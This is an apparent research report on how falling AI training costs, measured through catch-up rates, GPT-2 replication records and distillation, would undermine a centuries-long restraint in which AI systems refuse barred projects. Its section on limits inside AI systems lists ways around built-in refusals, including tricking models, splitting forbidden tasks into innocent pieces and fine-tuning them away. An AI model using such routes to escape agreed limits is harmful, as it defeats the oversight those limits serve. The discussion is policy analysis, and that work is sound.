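# The falling cost of training capable AI models during a long period of restraint

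## Why the cost of training matters for a long period of restraint

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, deliberates about what it ultimately wants before it takes irreversible steps. The usual example of such a step is settling other star systems. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), brought the idea to general readers. Holding back for so long would require enforcement, and one option is to have AI systems that decline to help with the barred projects. This enforcement weakens if an outsider can train an equally capable system that does help, and the cost of training a system to any given level of capability has been falling fast.

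### How long the restraint would have to last

Ord describes three phases in which humanity first reaches "existential security", then undertakes the reflection, and then tries to achieve its potential. *What is existential security* quotes him describing the first phase as a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Existential risk here means the risk of extinction or of some equally permanent ruin. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes his definition of the reflection, which describes a time to consider which possible future would be best. Ord guesses that this would be worth centuries or more. He expects ordinary life and most kinds of progress to continue meanwhile, and he would allow even longer for a decision such as whether to settle other galaxies.

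MacAskill's book describes the long reflection as a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022) quotes the book's estimate that "many centuries" of this would be worthwhile before humanity spreads to the stars. MacAskill had suggested much longer periods in two 2018 interviews, collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). In one, ten billion people debate for 10,000 years, and in the other the period is perhaps a million years. Because humanity may last for billions of years, MacAskill compares tens of thousands of years of reflection to a few minutes of thought before a person chooses a career. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future.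 The provisional list of its features includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

In an article excerpted in Schubert (2021), *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that preventing irreversible change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few particular dangers such as nuclear war. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, records the related criticism that getting existential risk close to zero would itself require large irreversible decisions, for instance on global governance, that the reflection was supposed to inform. Falling training costs make both objections more pressing. Coordination has to reach everyone who can afford to train a dangerous model, and that group grows as the price drops. Controls on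 computing strict enough to stop all of them permanently might be the kind of commitment that the reflection was meant to postpone.

Even if the chance that restraint fails in any given year is small enough to tolerate for a decade, restraint is almost certain to fail at some point over ten thousand years. That yearly chance (the hazard rate) may not stay small if training gets cheaper.

### Limits inside the AI systems

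The most detailed proposal for building restraint into AI comes from international law. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes AI agents that would obey the state that runs them except where obedience would breach a designated treaty. AI agents are systems that take an instruction in plain language and carry it out over many steps on their own. Before accepting a goal or acting on it, an agent would look for provisions that the action might violate, work out how to interpret them and estimate how likely a breach is. It would refuse if that likelihood exceeded the legal risk the treaty allows. Much of the proposal's appeal is that states could trust each other's compliance with fewer inspectors on site.

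*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) uses a historical parallel to show how AI systems could stop a project by refusing to help. In 1991 the leaders of the Soviet coup ordered the Alpha Group special forces to storm the Russian White House; the commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. Large projects need many skilled workers. If AI systems come to do most of the skilled work, such projects will depend on their cooperation, as the coup depended on the soldiers'. The paper also describes a scenario in which two rival states' AI systems follow a jointly negotiated and verified constitution, so that each government knows what the other's systems will not do. In a long reflection, the constitution would list the barred projects, and the AI systems would refuse to do the engineering for a group that wanted to send out a settlement fleet early.

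There are several ways around such limits. MacAskill and Davidson concede that users may trick a model into compliance, split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further to change its behaviour). Maas and Olasunkanmi note that if the rule binds only some of a state's agents, the state can route the forbidden work through another department. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the feasibility of shared behaviour rules as medium, "but maybe very difficult", and estimate the development time at one year to perhaps a hundred.

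Most research on protecting a model against hostile fine-tuning assumes that the attacker uses less than 1% of the computing that went into the original training. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state cheating on a treaty might use more than 100% if it could do so secretly. But anyone prepared to use that much could instead train a new model that never had the limits, however good the safeguards inside existing models are. The cost of training a new model is therefore the upper limit on the price of an unrestrained model, meaning a capable model trained without the agreed limits. Poor safeguards or stolen files can make the actual price lower.

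A single capable model trained outside the restraint would be a gap in it, but would not necessarily make it fail. Because software can be copied easily, one successful training run can yield as many AI workers as its owner has chips to run. The model could do damage even under its owner's control. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger lies in the power that very advanced AI confers, and in how far it lowers the barriers to making dangerous technologies. But the owner would still need chips, materials and time, and the many restrained AI systems elsewhere might notice. How effectively those systems could oppose the owner depends on what everyone else has agreed not to do.

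### Restraint on use and restraint on development

Under restraint on use, AI development continues, but AI systems decline to help with barred projects. Governments can also restrain development itself by halting or capping the training of more capable systems. The two kinds of restraint can be combined, but they have different effects on a would-be defector, someone who intends to train an unrestrained model in breach of the agreement.

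Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* distinguishes two simultaneous effects of more efficient training. A given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). If everyone shares the improvements and nobody changes their spending, latecomers reach the old frontier while the leaders advance beyond it.

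If restraint limits only how AI is used, researchers will keep finding better methods and chipmakers will keep improving chips. The price of any given level of capability will then fall quickly for everyone, including those who intend to break the restraint. But by the time a defector obtains that capability, the leaders will have stronger models. Heim and Pilz suggest that these stronger models could find weaknesses in software before weaker models exploit them. They also warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker so much that better defensive models help little.

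Restraint on development slows the fall in cost, since fewer people work on the methods and fewer buyers pay for better chips. It also makes the leaders give up the performance effect, the use of cheaper training to build more capable models, so anyone who catches up with them will stay level and anyone who goes further will lead the world. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a version in which the NATO states and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke states that such a cap would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models trained beneath it. The scheme is vulnerable to a state outside the agreement that was far behind but acquires enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit, bringing it roughly level with the signatories. The fastest construction of a frontier data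 centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that members be able to withdraw at four months' notice. Finke also thinks that a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is a likely ground for ending the treaty under the general law of treaties, which lets parties leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. An outsider's training run could therefore end the agreement before anyone had used the resulting model.

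Which kind of restraint holds up better when training is cheap depends on whether causing harm takes a fixed level of capability or more capability than others have. If a barred project needs only a certain level of skill and nobody can reverse it afterwards, progress in the rest of the world offers little protection, and slowing the fall in cost matters a great deal. If the project can succeed only by outmatching those who would object, restraint on use gives the objectors the advantage.

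### What training is, and what "from scratch" covers

A model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for computing with them. The weights start at random values. In training, a computer feeds the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word fragment with the real one, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on examples and feedback about how to behave. Refusals come mostly from this later stage, so a developer who skips it or uses different examples gets a model without those limits.

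Nearly all the work of training a model is multiplication and addition. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. (FLOP/s measures a chip's speed, in operations per second.) A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text. By that rule, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros.

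Training from scratch means starting from those random values, with no weights copied from an existing model. This rules out using stolen weights. It also rules out fine-tuning a model with published weights, which Heim and Pilz treat as a separate and irreversible route by which capabilities spread. The developer can still use anything public, including published methods, open-source software and text from the internet, some of it written by other AI systems. A defector in the fortieth year of a restraint period could therefore use whatever the rest of the world had published over those forty years.

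The target is a fixed capability, that of the best model that existed when the restraint period began. A model that matches it is frontier-equivalent, however much better the leading models have become since. The cost of staying at the frontier can rise while the cost of any fixed capability falls, because leading developers spend more each time to go further. The fixed target is more useful for an agreement about irreversible acts, since a model that could have helped with a barred project in the first year can still help in the hundredth. However, nobody knows how capable the best models will be when the period begins. In the 2018 interviews, MacAskill pictured the reflection beginning with far greater technological power than today's. In that case, the first frontier-equivalent model would be far more capable, and perhaps far more expensive, than any model that exists now.

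### What a training run costs

The cost of a frontier-equivalent model has two parts:

cost = (FLOP required × price per FLOP) + data, staff and failed experiments

The FLOP required for a given capability fall as algorithmic efficiency rises, meaning that better methods and data yield more capability from each unit of training compute. The catch-up rate is the factor by which this requirement shrinks each year. The price per FLOP falls as price-performance, the amount of computing that a dollar of hardware buys, rises. The computing bill is the FLOP required multiplied by the price per FLOP, so the yearly improvements in the two also multiply. If the FLOP required fall by a factor of 3 each year, and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, the computing bill falls by a factor of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 a year.

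As an illustration with round numbers, suppose that a training run initially needs 10²⁵ FLOP, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and data, staff and failed experiments cost a constant $5 million.

| Year | FLOP required | FLOP per dollar | Computing bill | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ | $10 million | $15 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | $2.2 million | $7.2 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | $490,000 | $5.5 million |
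| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 7.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5,400 | $5.0 million |

Costs have fallen this steeply on a small scale. Heim and Pilz report that training a program to classify images at 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But they measure only the bracket, and they assume that the developer already has enough data. By the fifth year in the table, the bracket is close to zero and the total barely changes.

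The other costs may not hold steady. Failed experiments also use computing, so part of their cost falls along with the cost of the training run, and someone who repeats a published result can skip many of the dead ends. Secrecy raises costs, because a covert project cannot hire openly. AI help with the engineering could lower them. Scher and Thiergart worry about AI systems that do the research needed to evade controls on training, and a sensible list of projects that AI systems are barred from helping with would include training unrestrained models.

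The yearly factors would probably shrink under restraint as well. If they dropped from 3 and 1.5 to 1.2 and 1.1, the computing bill would fall by a factor of only 1.32 a year, and a thousandfold reduction would take 25 years instead of less than five. That slowdown would be a large success for a treaty meant to last a decade or two. Over the centuries that Ord and MacAskill have in mind, it would delay cheap training by only a generation, unless the cost stopped falling at a level that most would-be defectors still could not afford.

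## How fast the computing needed for a given capability has fallen

The factor of 3 a year in the example above is close to the best-known estimate of the catch-up rate, which is based on models from 2012 to 2023. Estimates published since late 2025 range from 2.5× to 60× a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls a thousandfold in a little over six years at 3× a year, and in less than two years at 60×. The estimates disagree partly because the data are thin and partly because researchers use the same name for different quantities.

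### Catching up and moving ahead

The fall in the computing needed for a given capability is usually called "algorithmic progress", although the term normally includes gains from better data. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, divides it into two kinds in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is how much less training compute a later developer needs to reach a capability than the first developer did. Frontier progress is how much more capable better methods make the best models for a given amount of compute.

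Catch-up is fairly easy to observe because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure. To know how far methods improved between 2012 and 2025, researchers would need to train a model with 2012 methods and 2025 computing power, which nobody has done. In practice, they train a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

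The catch-up rate can differ from the rate of progress at the frontier because a latecomer has advantages that the leader lacked. The latecomer knows that the capability is attainable, may have read how the leader reached it, and can train on text generated by the leader's model. A defector who wants a model that matches the frontier is a latecomer, so the catch-up rate determines how quickly the compute they need falls. Progress at the frontier affects the defector only indirectly, through the strength of everyone else's models.

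### Two ways of measuring

The simpler method is to draw a trend line. A researcher chooses a capability level, such as a certain score on an index of tests, and lists, in order of release, the models that reach it. They keep only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope of the line is the catch-up rate at that level.

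Scher checked this approach on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. A tenfold fall in that time equals about 40× a year.

Trend lines are unreliable when only a few models define them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall about 240 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. The difference arose because OpenAI already had better methods than xAI and the release dates happened to be close together, not because OpenAI made training five times more efficient in a month.

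The alternative is to fit a statistical model of compute, capability and date. Ho and colleagues first combined scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 AI models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe, so that compute was the main difference between them. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Each model's capability and compute then give its b, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. For capability to stay the same while b rises, compute must fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

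Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone implies 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20×, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also assumed that k never changes, which leaves out improvements in method that help larger training runs more.

### The estimates

The familiar figure of 3× a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models, comparing them by how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and from an older collection, the Penn Treebank. In the statistical model, prediction errors shrink as the number of weights and the amount of training text increase, and each weight and fragment of text becomes more effective at a constant yearly rate. The researchers found that the compute needed for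 a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a 2.7× reduction each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the text-prediction stage, and omits the later post-training stages, in which developers now teach models to reason at length.

Anson Ho, a lead author of both papers, reviewed the field in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. Ho concedes that the 2024 paper relied on an implicit assumption that every laboratory had equally good methods on any given date. According to the economist Parker Whitfill, this could bias the result in either direction, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

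Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability, a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. From two families of models, they estimated how much the horizon lengthens when only compute increases. Compute growth explained only part of the increase since 2019. They attributed the rest to better methods and data, which they estimated had cut the compute needed for a given horizon by a factor of 3.5 a year. This estimate includes some gains from post-training.

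Scher used trend lines on models from 2023 to 2025, with capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Each threshold on the index had its own slope. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average using Scher's own weights was 57×, rounded to 60× in the title. After considering other evidence, Scher gave a personal estimate of 20× for the coming year.

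Ho's best guess in a review is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, counting all training compute, though Ho treats the number as very rough. One comparison in the review gives a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far better on a broad knowledge test.

The newest estimate, about 2.5× a year, is also one of the lowest. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reached it in October 2026 by pooling four estimates. Tadepalli wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so half the weight went to the cost of running models. That half comes from work by the group of Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, whose *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result fell 5× to 10× a year,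 with about 3× due to better algorithms. Tadepalli's lower figure is therefore not evidence that progress in training has slowed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the institute's work, shows no overall estimate newer than Ho's review.

| Estimate | Method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3×; 1.5× to 64× with updated data (95%) |
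| Ho and colleagues (2025), main estimate | Statistical model | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), simple regression | Statistical model | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct observation | Trend lines | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across capability levels |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model, time horizons | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
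| Scher (2025), in the MIRI analysis | Trend lines, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 30,000× across capability levels |
| Scher (2025), personal estimate | Judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Anson Ho (2026), for Epoch AI | Judgement after review | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Pooled, half from running costs | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

Rates between 2× and 6× a year fall within almost every range in the table. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the studies share much of their data. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so Scher and Whitfill's team both relied on Epoch AI's estimates of it, and the Llama 3.1 models helped determine the results of both Whitfill's paper and Ho's 2025 paper. For judging what a defector would face today, the higher estimates have the advantage of covering recent models and at least part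 of post-training.

Estimates in policy documents span this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the annual fall at 2× to 6×, citing a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts it at 3× to 60×. A thousandfold fall in compute would take ten years at 2× a year, three years at 10× and less than two at 50×.

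### Objections to the fastest estimates

Soon after Scher's analysis appeared, one critic argued that a few wasteful models had produced the result. Developers had reportedly used extra compute on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model to make up for inefficient methods, so the next models to match them looked remarkably efficient. When Scher recalculated without those two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still considered the method unreliable because its slopes ranged from about 2× to tens of thousands.

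This criticism affects the median less than the headline figure. At one threshold, a score of 45, the trend line implies a fall of 30,000× a year, partly because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that score about a week after Grok 3 with much less compute. Without Grok 3, the implied fall is still more than 3,000× a year, far too fast to be a plausible general rate. Leaving out that threshold, with Scher's other weights unchanged, reduces the weighted average from 57× to about 25×.

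Another objection is that a cheap new model could match an expensive old one on benchmarks and still be worse at real work. Newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at popular benchmarks, and the test questions may have leaked into their training text. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. Ho and colleagues looked for the effect in their 2025 data by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks they ignore. Measured capability was only 0.12 units higher on the published ones, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. Training aimed at benchmarks therefore probably explains only a small part of the fall.

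The critic also pointed out that many recent models need more computation at run time. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate work before it answers, which can make up for less training. The newer of Scher's two Alibaba models costs more to run on the same tests than the older one because it writes much more. Scher replied that running costs are usually small compared with what a malicious user could spend, and cited a study in which AI systems produced working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic thought running costs do matter for the most demanding work models can now do.

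A defector who needs one design or one cyberattack can afford a model that is cheap to train but expensive to run. But defectors who want thousands of AI engineers to work for years on a settlement fleet would lose much of the savings from training to the cost of running them.

In September 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 20 times less, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200 times less. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13 times less, with an interval of roughly 4 to 63 times less.

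That date has passed, and nobody appears to have published a check of either forecast. A check would require good estimates of the compute used to train small, efficient models, and an index that still measured the same thing. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change its mix of tests, in which case a score of 65 would no longer mean what it did in 2025. The two forecasts' intervals also overlap so much that most outcomes would have fitted both. Even the critic of the 60× figure expected a fall of about 13× in a year on this measure, while warning that the measure would overstate the true rate of catch-up.

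### What it costs to match GPT-2

Repeated attempts to match one old model give a cleaner comparison because the target stays the same. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has since tried to match it as cheaply as possible with an open-source project called nanochat. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000 in total. By January 2026 Karpathy could beat GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests in 3.04 hours, on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

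Contributors have continued to reduce the record time, from 2.76 hours in early February 2026 to 2.02 hours in March. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026) lists a record of 1.65 hours by June, but it is a machine-written summary on a programmer's personal site and so a weaker source than Karpathy's own figures. At January's hourly price, 1.65 hours costs about $40, roughly 1,100 times less than in 2019.

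These are falls in the whole computing bill, including the effect of cheaper chips. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the 600-fold fall might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.3× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× |
| Optimisation (software that uses the chips more fully) | 2.5× | 1.14× |
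| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| All together | 600× | 2.5× |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend, a rise of about 30% a year in computing per dollar. Byrnes, who says he has no expertise in training language models, chose the others as a plausible set that multiplies to 600, and did not check them in detail. Taken at face value, the figures imply a slow catch-up rate. Optimisation mostly saves money by keeping chips busy, without reducing the number of operations. That leaves algorithms and data, which together reduced the FLOP required by a factor of 40, or 1.7× a year.

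*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) divides an earlier part of the fall differently. In 2024 Karpathy matched GPT-2, which originally cost roughly $50,000 to train, for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to fewer FLOP, which leaves a factor of a little over 2 for software that uses the chips better. The inputs are so uncertain that software's contribution could be close to nothing or fairly large.

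Gundlach also analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest holds the training data constant, so its records isolate the effect of better methods. Gundlach estimates from these and earlier results that methods at this scale improved by about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026, or 2.2× if better data and better use of it are included. Over seven years, 1.6× a year is nearly 30×, much more than the 5× that Byrnes allows for algorithms. Gundlach suspects that some of the contest's tricks would not work on larger models.

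All these figures are well below Ho's best guess of 10× a year, possibly in part because GPT-2 is small. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some improvements save a larger share of the compute on bigger runs. GPT-2 also predates the post-training that has greatly raised the scores of recent models. The GPT-2 record shows that the cost of training a small model can fall more than twofold a year for seven years, but it does not set an upper limit on the rate for a frontier-equivalent model.

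### Better data and stronger teachers

At 10× a year, training should have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. The two models' designs differ far too little to explain that, and Ho's Epoch AI review concludes that most of the gain probably came from better data. Early developers used loosely filtered web pages. Developers now remove poor text, adjust the mix of subjects, pay experts to write examples and generate more with AI. A model trained mostly on useful text needs less of it, and so less compute, to reach a given score. When nanochat switched to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset in March 2026, the record fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

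Gundlach estimates that data quality alone accounts for a gain of only 2× to 4× over the period, compared with Byrnes's 8× for data as a whole. OpenAI apparently trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, whereas later developers who matched it used more varied text and went through it once. On this view, OpenAI could have saved a good deal of computing by collecting more text of the same quality.

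Estimates of the catch-up rate count only FLOP, so they leave out the cost of better data. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Some of the measured saving in compute has therefore become spending on data, a separate term in the cost formula given earlier. A defector avoids that expense only if someone has published data of similar quality. The educational web text behind nanochat's January result was public, but the expert-written material that leading companies buy is mostly proprietary.

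The largest reductions in compute come from distillation, in which a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). These outputs are usually cleaner and more informative than ordinary text, so the student learns more from each example. An early example was DistilBERT, a compact version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer weights, and training it took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Distillation counts here as training from scratch if the student starts with random weights. DistilBERT does not count because its developers started it with some of BERT's weights.

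Estimates of training compute normally count only the student's run, so DistilBERT's 3% appears as a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. If the teacher took 100 units of compute and the student took 3, the measured requirement falls from 100 to 3, although the two runs together used 103. Someone who had to train the teacher first would save nothing. Distillation also offers no low-compute way to surpass the most capable existing models, since it mainly passes on what the teacher can already do.

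It is hard to say how much distillation raises the published estimates. Ho and colleagues' 2025 analysis gave 6× a year without distilled models and 5× with them, so there is no sign of a large effect. But companies often do not disclose whether they used distillation, and some models counted as undistilled may have learned from a stronger one. Scher thinks a measure of catch-up should include distilled models anyway, because later developers will use whatever models exist.

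That reasoning applies well to a defector, because anyone trying to match a frontier model has a suitable teacher from the first day and needs only enough of its outputs. The teacher's owners can deny access, as Anthropic reportedly did to OpenAI's employees, and a restrained model would refuse to produce examples of barred work. But the owners could not recall the code, explanations and scientific reasoning that their models had generated and that were already public, and these would help train a student model in general skills.

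Distillation may not lower costs by the same factor every year. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that inventing distillation gives one large improvement, and that small models then improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that small models get better whenever their teachers do, so a smaller student of a newer teacher can match a larger student of an older one. If Byrnes is right, halting development would end these savings once students had learned what they could from the last generation of teachers. Restricting only the use of models would not end them, because each new generation would provide better teachers.

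## Whether algorithms would keep improving under restraint

Every estimate of the catch-up rate comes from a period in which developers used far more compute each year and published much of what they learned. In the decade or so up to 2023, the compute used to train language models grew about ten-million-fold, while better methods made each operation roughly ten thousand times as productive. Restraint on the use of AI would leave those conditions in place, but restraint on development would stop the growth in compute and might also end open publication. Methods would then probably still improve, but more slowly. The best evidence on the size of the slowdown comes from a study that tried to identify which past inventions mattered.

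### Improvements that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's 2024 paper implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern language model of 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most components mattered little. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer mathematical function inside each layer by 1.17, and newer schedules for shrinking the weight adjustments during training by less than 1.05.

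The gains also overlapped. When four components were measured separately, their gains multiplied to about 3.5×, but a model with all four replaced at once needed only 1.33× as much compute as the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T because the parts do not suit each other. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for better data and two techniques they had not tested, the total gain for small models was less than 100×.

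They found most of the missing gain by training models of several sizes. Before 2017 the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one fragment at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The Transformer, which replaced them, can look back at every earlier fragment directly. Both designs improve steadily with compute, but the Transformer improves faster. Suppose that as compute C grows, the LSTM's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) and the Transformer's in proportion to C^(−b), with b larger than a. The factor by which switching designs reduces the compute required is then proportional to

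C^(1 − a/b)

In the paper's first version, this factor was about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷, so it slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, a change in method whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Another such improvement is the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, under which developers train smaller models on more text for the same compute. The rule makes almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but reduces the compute needed for the largest runs by a factor of ten or more.

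Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses these results to compare the actual growth in efficiency with what it would have been at constant compute:

| Training compute | Gain in efficiency, 2017–2025 | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as it did historically | 21,400× | about 7 months | 3.5× |
| Stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155× | about 13 months | 1.9× |

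Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 2.6× gain to all other changes in method and a 3× gain to better data. Together these make about 8× over eight years, or 1.3× a year. The NanoGPT speedrun gave a higher rate, about 1.6× a year, but its contestants spend years perfecting tricks for a single model, so their rate may be too high for models in general.

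The larger figure in the table, a 21,400-fold gain at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, depends on the same trends continuing to about two million times the compute used in the experiments, which reached only about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Nobody has trained an LSTM of that size. The 155-fold figure is more secure because it is for 10¹⁸ FLOP, only about ten times beyond the experiments. A revised version of the paper cut the total gain for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930× to 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. If the difference between the two designs' exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, that total becomes 485× or 35,860×. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that researchers know little about how to tune large LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. However, an earlier study of speech models found the same pattern, with Transformers gaining more from extra compute than LSTMs.

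A series of ever-larger Transformers with the same modern design appears to become 63% more efficient each year when the baseline is LSTMs, but it shows no progress when the baseline is an older type of Transformer, because its advantage stays at 2×. This difference matters for a defector, who starts with the methods in use when the restraint period begins. Only inventions made after that date can reduce the compute needed for a frontier-equivalent model, so a long record of growth relative to LSTMs does not guarantee further savings.

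These experiments cover only text-prediction training and stop at methods from 2023, so they omit some of the most important recent changes. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the later move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in that training. A rate of 1.3× a year is therefore better seen as a low estimate for fixed compute than as a measurement of everything developers learned.

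### Slower progress in the past, less certainty about the future

Forethought draws opposing conclusions from the importance of scale. If compute stops growing, the obvious forecast is slower algorithmic progress, because past progress at constant compute was slower than researchers had believed. A hard limit on the size of training runs would then stay effective for longer than a catch-up rate of 3× a year implies, and governments would have less need to ban research as well.

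But the same finding makes past progress a less reliable guide. Forethought pictures a separate stock of possible improvements at each scale, which researchers can find only once they have enough compute to see the differences they make. The stock at 10³² FLOP might be much richer than the one researchers have explored at 10²⁷. The effect of a cap would therefore depend on its level. A cap well below the existing frontier would confine researchers to scales they had already searched for years. If governments instead froze compute just after a rapid build-up, researchers would have a largely unexplored scale to work at, and efficiency could rise quickly for some time.

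Scale may matter even more than the LSTM experiments suggest. Gundlach and colleagues put the compute saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each fragment of text, at a fixed 2×. Forethought cites two other studies in which the saving grows with compute. One put it at 7× for runs of 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20× for runs of 10²⁰. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, works poorly on small models because they succeed too rarely to learn much, though the evidence is only suggestive. Some other improvements help less at larger scale. One study found that filtering out poor text helps small training runs, but that with enough compute it is better not to filter at all.

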